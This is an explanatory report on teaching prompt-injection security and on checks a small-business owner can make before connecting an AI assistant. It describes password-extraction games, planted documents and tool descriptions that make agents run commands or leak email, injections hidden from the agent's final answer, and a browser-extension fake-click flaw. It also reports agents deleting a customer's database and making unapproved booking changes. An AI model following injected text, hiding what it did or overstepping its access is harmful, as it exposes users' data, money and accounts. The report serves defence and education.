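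OWASP's agentic list also uses the term more narrowly in its third entry, identity and privilege abuse. Berenstein (2025), in *OWASP top 10 for agentic applications 2026*, gives the example of an agent with few privileges that passes a payment request to a finance agent, which trusts the request because it came from inside the company. A learner who meets the term there could easily conclude that it requires two agents, although one assistant and one email are enough.

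### Gandalf's seven levels

Gandalf is a free online game from the security company Lakera. A chatbot knows a password, and the player types messages to get it out. Mathys (2023), in *You shall not pass*, explains the defence at each level:

| Level | Defence |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | The system prompt forbids the model to reveal the password |
| 3 | A program blocks any answer that contains the password |
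| 4 | A second model reads the message and the answer, looking for a leak |
| 5 | A program blocks messages that contain "password" or "secret" |
| 6 | A second model blocks messages that ask about the password |
| 7 | The defences from levels 3, 4 and 6 together |

The instruction from level 2 stays in place throughout. A player soon finds that the model doesn't always obey it, and that a filter looking for exact words misses the same information in another form. Level 4 is harder because a model can recognise a disguised answer, but that model looks at one exchange at a time and can miss a secret revealed in pieces. The levels don't get steadily harder. Mathys calls level 4 one of the hardest, and Lakera was surprised at how easily people beat level 6.

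No level uses the best defence, which is to withhold the password from the model. The 2026 LLM list makes this point in its "hidden context exposure" entry, which tells developers to assume that users can discover anything in the context window.

Many people have played Gandalf. CS50's *Ready Player 50* describes a version for which Harvard's introductory computing course gave certificates to anyone who finished all seven levels. Schneier on Security's *Practice Your Security Prompting Skills* (2023) calls the game "a great teaching tool", though its author was stuck on level 7 and asked readers for hints. Mathys says 8% of players get past that level, while The Stack reports that 200,000 out of more than a million have, which would be at most 20%. The figures come from different times, and later players may have had more hints.

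### What Gandalf's players revealed

In October and November 2024, Lakera also ran a research version of the game that randomly assigned players to one of three OpenAI models and one of three kinds of chatbot: a general assistant, a summariser, or one limited to certain topics. Pfister and colleagues collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players.

The last level combined a word filter, a second model that acted as a checker, and a long defensive system prompt. Between 2.9% and 6.4% of the players who tried it got the password, depending on the kind of chatbot. These rates partly reflect players' patience, because giving up counts as a failed attack.

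The researchers sent the final prompt from each session to all three defences to find out whether they stop the same attacks. Only 14.5% of the prompts failed against all three, so the defences catch different attacks and are stronger together. Locking players out after three suspicious messages would have stopped 75% of the attacks that none of the defences caught individually. However, combining defences and locking players out both block more honest users. The defensive system prompts also had a less obvious drawback, since they shortened the model's answers to ordinary questions even when it didn't refuse.

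Players beat fewer levels on average against the summariser and the topic chatbot than against the general assistant, which Pfister and colleagues take as encouraging evidence for giving a model a narrow job. But at the last level, players did better against the summariser and the topic chatbot, perhaps because only the strongest players got that far in these harder versions.

Pfister and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the defences, because they put more work into some than others. The researchers all worked at Lakera, which sells such defences, but they published the data for others to check.

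### Why it mostly teaches direct injection

In Gandalf, the player is both the user and the attacker, so no one else can be harmed. The chatbot has no mailbox or tools, and the player gets an immediate reply to a wrong guess, which helps with the next one. Someone attacking a company by email usually gets no reply and has to write text that works inside another person's task. Blocking an email attacker is also harder than locking out a suspicious player, because the attacker can use a new address each time.

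The summariser in the 2024 experiment treated the player's message as text to summarise, which imitated an indirect attack. But the player still typed the message and saw the result, and Pfister and colleagues say they kept to direct attacks for simplicity.

Lakera's sequel, described in *Inside Agent Breaker*, comes closer, with ten imitation applications of five levels each. In some, the player controls only a PDF or web page that the application will read. In one, the player writes the description of a weather tool so that the agent leaks a user's email address, which is the trick Invariant Labs demonstrated with its malicious MCP tools. The game scores each attempt from 0 to 100, partly by how closely the output resembles the intended harmful result, and a score of 75 opens the next level. This shows players when they have partly succeeded, although an attempt to divert a real payment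 would either succeed or fail.

### A course that adds tools and documents

*A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025) describes a Portland State University course that follows the OWASP list. Students first try a prompt injection on a review site, then practise jailbreaking and extracting a hidden system prompt. The last exercise combines several of these ideas, using an agent that can search a collection of documents and run terminal commands. Students add a document containing an instruction, and when the agent finds it during a search, it runs a command that the user never asked for.

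The exercise shows better than Gandalf does why an injection matters, because the student can trace it from a piece of text to an action. It would also be easy to extend by repeating it without the terminal tool. GitHub's *A free hands-on course on AI security* has learners attack a model and then fix the weakness.

The "document poisoning" in the Portland State exercise is not training-data poisoning, because the model's weights never change and deleting the document ends the attack. Training-data poisoning is hard to reproduce in a classroom because students would have to train one model on clean data and another on poisoned data, then compare them. A small fine-tuning experiment would be the most practical way to demonstrate it.

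### Whether the teaching works

Bifröst, a teaching tool, comes closest to testing behaviour. It gives programming students an AI assistant set up to recommend insecure code, and according to *Aware but Unprepared* (2025), the instructor doesn't tell them this. The students work on two tasks, one on encryption and one on running system commands, and are free to reject the assistant's suggestions. Afterwards they receive a report on the security of the code they submitted. The exercise measures whether people look for flaws unprompted, which is much closer to ordinary work than a game they know is a hacking challenge.

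According to *Supporting Students Navigating LLM-Generated Insecure Code*, students in classes totalling 61 people were vulnerable to bad coding advice from AI, and a follow-up survey of 21 students found more scepticism towards AI output. The survey was voluntary, so the students who answered may have been the ones who took the lesson most seriously. Their reported scepticism is also weak evidence that they will write safer code.

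*Developing AI-Security Self-Efficacy Through Prompt Injection Research* reports that high-school students who learned to get past AI safeguards became significantly more confident in their ability to question and test AI systems. Confidence is useful if it keeps students interested in the subject, but it isn't the same as skill, and an overconfident user may be easier to attack.

No study appears to have checked whether learners went on to use or build AI systems more safely. Results from other security training give some reason to doubt that they do. *What goes wrong during phishing education* found no significant benefit from a game meant to teach people about fraudulent emails, though a better game might work. Knowing about software also doesn't guarantee careful use of it. The professional testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

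### Misunderstandings that introductions leave behind

Some mistakes follow from the way introductions teach the subject:

- **"Poisoning" always means bad training data.** Teachers also use the word for malicious tool descriptions, planted documents and false memories. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos*, a hacking game with $100,000 in prizes, includes tool poisoning, which again leaves the model itself unchanged.
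- **"Prompt injection" means the same thing to everyone.** Pfister and colleagues write "prompt attack" instead because some researchers use "injection" only for the indirect kind. A claim that a product resists prompt injection may therefore cover only one of the two.
- **Blocking suspicious phrases stops injection.** Many examples use a demand to ignore previous instructions, so a filter for that phrase looks like a solution. David C points out that an attacker has endless ways to reword it.
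- **Current models are as easy to fool as the ones in the games.** Lakera's experiment used models from 2024 or earlier, and the best models now ignore nearly all copied attacks. The opposite mistake is to try a few old tricks on a new model, see them fail and conclude that it is safe.
- **An agent that does damage has gone rogue.** Sotiropoulos and colleagues use the deletion at Replit as their example of a rogue agent, and Sotiropoulos's slides wrongly describe the database as Replit's own rather than a customer's. A student who remembers the story as a rebellion may overlook the write access that made it possible.

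## What a non-specialist can check before using an AI assistant

The write access that let Replit's agent wipe a database is something a customer can check without knowing how a language model works. Suppose the owner of a small catering company wants an AI assistant to answer enquiries, book events and keep track of suppliers' bills. The assistant can connect to her email, calendar, files and payment account. For each connection, she can ask four questions:

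1. What can the assistant read?
2. Who else can write what it reads?
3. What can it do without asking her?
4. Can she undo the result?

Before connecting an assistant, services usually list the permissions it would get, which helps her answer the first and third questions. To answer the second, she has to think about who sends her things.

### Email, calendar, files and payments

The table gives typical answers if she accepts every permission. Services differ, so she should check her own, especially how long each keeps deleted items.

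| Connection | What it can read | Who else can write there | What it could do | Can she undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Customers' details, bank letters, password-reset links | Anyone who has her address | Send, forward or delete messages | Deleted mail, usually; sent mail, no |
| Calendar | Events and customers' addresses | Anyone who can send her an invitation | Move or cancel bookings | The entry, yes; the notice a customer received, no |
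| Files | Contracts, staff records, price lists | Her staff, and anyone whose documents she saves | Change, delete or share files | Changes, if the service keeps old versions; sharing, no |
| Payment account | Balances and customers' payments | Anyone who sends a bill, or a payment with a note | Pay or refund people | Often not |

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, recommends giving agents read-only access where possible and requiring a person's approval before they send outside emails, delete data or make payments. If an assistant had read-only access to a business owner's email, it would draft replies and she would send them. An injected instruction then couldn't make it delete her mail or send customers a false bank account number from her real address.

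Read-only access doesn't prevent data theft, though. EchoLeak could send data out just by having Copilot display an image. She therefore also has to limit what the assistant can read. Her main mailbox contains password-reset links that could open her other accounts, so she can set up a separate address for enquiries and connect only that one. A successful attack could still expose customers' enquiries, but not the rest of her mail.

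An assistant's mistakes in a calendar can also affect other people. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, warned the public about a case that ABC News had reported, in which no attacker was involved. An AI assistant trying to book gym classes for a user made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system to reserve them outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal. A caterer's assistant might similarly cancel a small event to make room for a larger one, so the caterer lets it add provisional entries to a separate calendar and confirms the bookings herself.

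She shares one folder of menus, price lists and unpaid bills, which the assistant can read but not change. She doesn't connect the payment account. The assistant can tell her which bills are due, and she pays them on the bank's own site. If an account number has changed, she calls the supplier on a phone number she already has, because a false account number can reach her through the assistant's summary as easily as through the bill.

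She also has to consider the connections together. An attack like EchoLeak needs private data, an attacker's text and a way to send data out, and each can come from a different connection. A folder of contracts becomes riskier once the same assistant reads her email, so she should ask the four questions again whenever she adds a connection. The answers can also justify giving an assistant more freedom. A sports club could let an assistant edit its public fixture list without approval, as long as somebody keeps a copy.

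### Attacks that the final answer leaves out

The assistant's answer may not show its owner that an attack has succeeded. In *Will the User Ever Know?* (August 2026), Lee, Kim and Lee measured how often an injection succeeds without any sign in the agent's final answer. They ran 949 test cases on four models, each case pairing an ordinary AgentDojo task with an injected one. With no defence, their attack succeeded in 32% to 55% of cases, depending on the model. In 18% to 38% of all cases, it succeeded and the answer didn't reveal it.

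An agent's answer tends to describe whatever the agent did last. It usually reports the attacker's instruction if it stops after carrying it out, but if it then returns to the user's request, it usually reports only the request. For example, a user might ask what they spent in March, and a transaction record might contain an instruction to change their password. The agent could change the password, then add up the transactions and report only the correct total. The user couldn't detect the attack by reading that answer more carefully, because nothing in it is wrong.

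A detector that screened incoming text reduced successful hidden attacks to between 5% and 8% of cases, but most of the attacks that still got through were hidden. An older attack that Lee and colleagues used for comparison, which wasn't designed for concealment, also went unmentioned in 10% to 35% of cases.

These percentages don't apply to the best current assistants, because the four models tested were older and follow injected instructions much more often. An AI model also judged whether each answer revealed the attack, although its judgements agreed well with human reviewers' on the cases they checked. The study didn't include real users, who might overlook a brief mention in a long answer, or might learn of the attack in another way, such as an automatic email about the new password.

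The caterer can find better evidence in records that the assistant doesn't write, such as her sent-mail folder and her bank's alerts. An alert on her phone is more reliable than the sent-mail folder, because an assistant with full access to her mail could delete messages it sent. But both show an action only after it happens, so they help most when she can still undo it.

### When another browser extension gives the orders

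Careful permissions are effective only if the assistant follows instructions from the right person. In July 2026, a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, showed that an assistant can follow instructions from the wrong source even when the model has read no malicious text. Manifold Security discovered the flaw, and The Hacker News (2026) confirmed it by inspecting the extension's code.

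The extension had nine built-in tasks that a click on Claude's website could start. Three of them read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. The extension didn't check whether a person had made the click, so any other extension that could run code on that site could fake one. An attacker couldn't write their own instructions, because Anthropic had restricted outside requests to the nine tasks in May, after an earlier flaw called ClaudeBleed. Manifold demonstrated the fake click, but The Hacker News doesn't report that anyone's mail was stolen.

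The flaw's severity depended on the user's settings. In the default mode, the user had to click an approval box before Claude read anything, and Manifold rated the severity at 7.7 out of 10. In a mode called "Act without asking", the task ran immediately, and Manifold rated it at 9.6.

Choosing a better model made no difference because the flaw was in the extension. Manifold reported the flaw on May 21, but the relevant code was unchanged eight releases later, and Anthropic had not released a patch by July 14. Anthropic's August announcement that the extension was generally available didn't mention the flaw.

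Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) advises users to turn off "Act without asking" and remove any extension they don't fully trust. Anthropic has since renamed the settings, and according to Hexnode, the mode that asks before each action is now called "Manually approve". Many accounts default to a third mode, "Automatically approve", which works like Claude Code's auto mode. This mode may not stop a fake click, because the click looks like a request from the user.

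Other browser assistants have had similar problems. In demonstrations, researchers at Forever Security used one malicious extension to reach the AI features of five products (The Hacker News, *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon*, 2026). The victim would have had to install the extension first, but it needed only two common permissions, one of which ad blockers also use. In Perplexity's Comet browser, the hijacked agent could read any file on the computer. Google and Microsoft have fixed the flaws in their browsers.

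The caterer can reduce this risk by running the assistant in a separate browser profile with no other extensions, where she doesn't log in to her bank.

### Which advice has evidence behind it

Official bodies tend to be more cautious than developers. The Australian Signals Directorate tells individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and not to give them broad access. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice in August, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes as guidance for organisations. The advice includes sandboxing, which a non-specialist is unlikely to set up alone.

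Developers' advice can also conflict with their marketing. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* promotes the extension as a way to work with internal dashboards and vendor portals through the user's existing logins. But Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* strongly advises against using it to manage financial accounts, open work accounts with sensitive company data, or visit sites containing other people's personal information. Taken literally, this advice would rule out using the extension on the caterer's mailbox. The safety page is the better guide because Anthropic has no commercial reason to exaggerate the risk.

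Some common advice has much better support than the rest:

| Advice | Support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit what the assistant can reach | Strong: it can't leak or delete what it can't reach | The task may need the data |
| Use current models and software | Good: newer models resist more attacks in tests | Surrounding software can still have flaws |
| Block ways for data to leave | Good: data theft needs a way out | The assistant can still give false answers |
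| Review each confirmation | Mixed | People stop reading, and the box may hide details |
| Watch for strange behaviour | Weak | The final answer may look normal |
| Give specific instructions | Only plausible | An injection can override a specific request |
| Stay on trusted sites | Only plausible | Strangers can post on trusted sites |
| Use antivirus and two-factor login | Only plausible against injection | The assistant is already logged in |

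The evidence for using current versions comes from Anthropic's own browser tests. Without extra safeguards, attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. With probes and the action classifier added, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. An attacker who adapts to these safeguards might do better, but the difference between the models is large enough to justify updating.

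ChatGPT has a setting, Lockdown Mode, for blocking data from leaving. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that it limits or turns off some features that connect ChatGPT to the web and outside services. The setting became available to personal accounts in June. Willison (2026) welcomes it and quotes OpenAI's warning that an injection in an uploaded file could still affect the accuracy of an answer. The caterer could turn it on when she works with customers' details and off when she needs live web pages.

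Anthropic's approval experiment showed that people refuse fewer dangerous commands as the requests accumulate, so reviewing confirmation requests is useful mainly when there are few of them. The caterer should therefore withhold any permission she doesn't need, instead of relying on refusing each misuse of it.

OpenAI advises users to give an agent a specific task rather than ask it to review their email and do whatever is needed. This is sensible, but OpenAI gives no test results for it, and a specific task did not prevent an attack in one of the company's own demonstrations. A user asked an agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent read a malicious email and, OpenAI reports, sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI used the attack to strengthen the agent.

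Some consumer guides add general security advice. For example, Comparitech's *What is a prompt injection attack?* recommends antivirus software and two-factor login. These help protect against malware and stolen passwords, but a second login step wouldn't stop an injection from misusing the caterer's account, because she has already given her assistant access to it.

### What only developers can change

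The caterer can choose what to connect to the assistant, which actions need her confirmation, and whether to install updates and use separate accounts. She can't retrain the model, remove poisoned text from its training data or redesign a confirmation box that hides half the message. If a product has a flaw like the fake click, she can only limit her exposure or stop using the product until the developer fixes it.

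The Australian Signals Directorate warns in its guide for small businesses that weaknesses in a provider's data sources or models can affect its customers. It suggests checking the provider's reputation and how it notifies customers of security incidents. These checks help a business choose a provider that is likely to respond well to an incident, but they can't show whether a particular model has been poisoned.

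Users cannot detect a poisoned model. The caterer can't scan an online assistant for backdoors, and she would learn almost nothing from a few test questions, since even medical benchmarks failed to reveal planted falsehoods.

She can check the answers that matter, though. Gradient Institute (2026) advises people to confirm an AI's answer with a reputable source or someone they trust before using it to make an important decision. If she asks whether a dish is safe for a customer with a severe nut allergy, she should read the ingredient labels and ask her suppliers. A second chatbot is a weaker check, because it may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages.

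Looking up the sources an assistant cites can catch errors whether or not an attacker caused them. The Australian guide describes a lawyer who submitted a court document in 2025 containing false cases generated by an AI. The lawyer hadn't checked them, and lost the right to own or operate a law practice. Looking up the cases would have shown that they were false.

### Someone who only chats

A person who only types questions to a chatbot, with no accounts or tools connected, faces much less risk because the chatbot can't send their email or spend their money. The usual danger is a bad answer. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre says prompt injection matters most when an AI is connected to files or tools.

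An attacker's text can still reach the chatbot if the user pastes in a document or the chatbot searches the web. Dang's *Prompt Injection*, a consumer warning from Germany's banking association, describes web pages with hidden instructions that get a chatbot to recommend fake sites or ask for personal information. This does harm only if users act on the answer, so they can protect themselves by going directly to a bank's or shop's site instead of following the chatbot's link, and by never giving a chatbot a password.

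Sharing personal information with an AI assistant can cause harm even without an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate reports that in early 2025 a contractor caused a serious data breach by uploading names, contact details and health records of people in a government program to an AI system. Someone who wants help with a document like that should remove anything that could identify a person before pasting it in.
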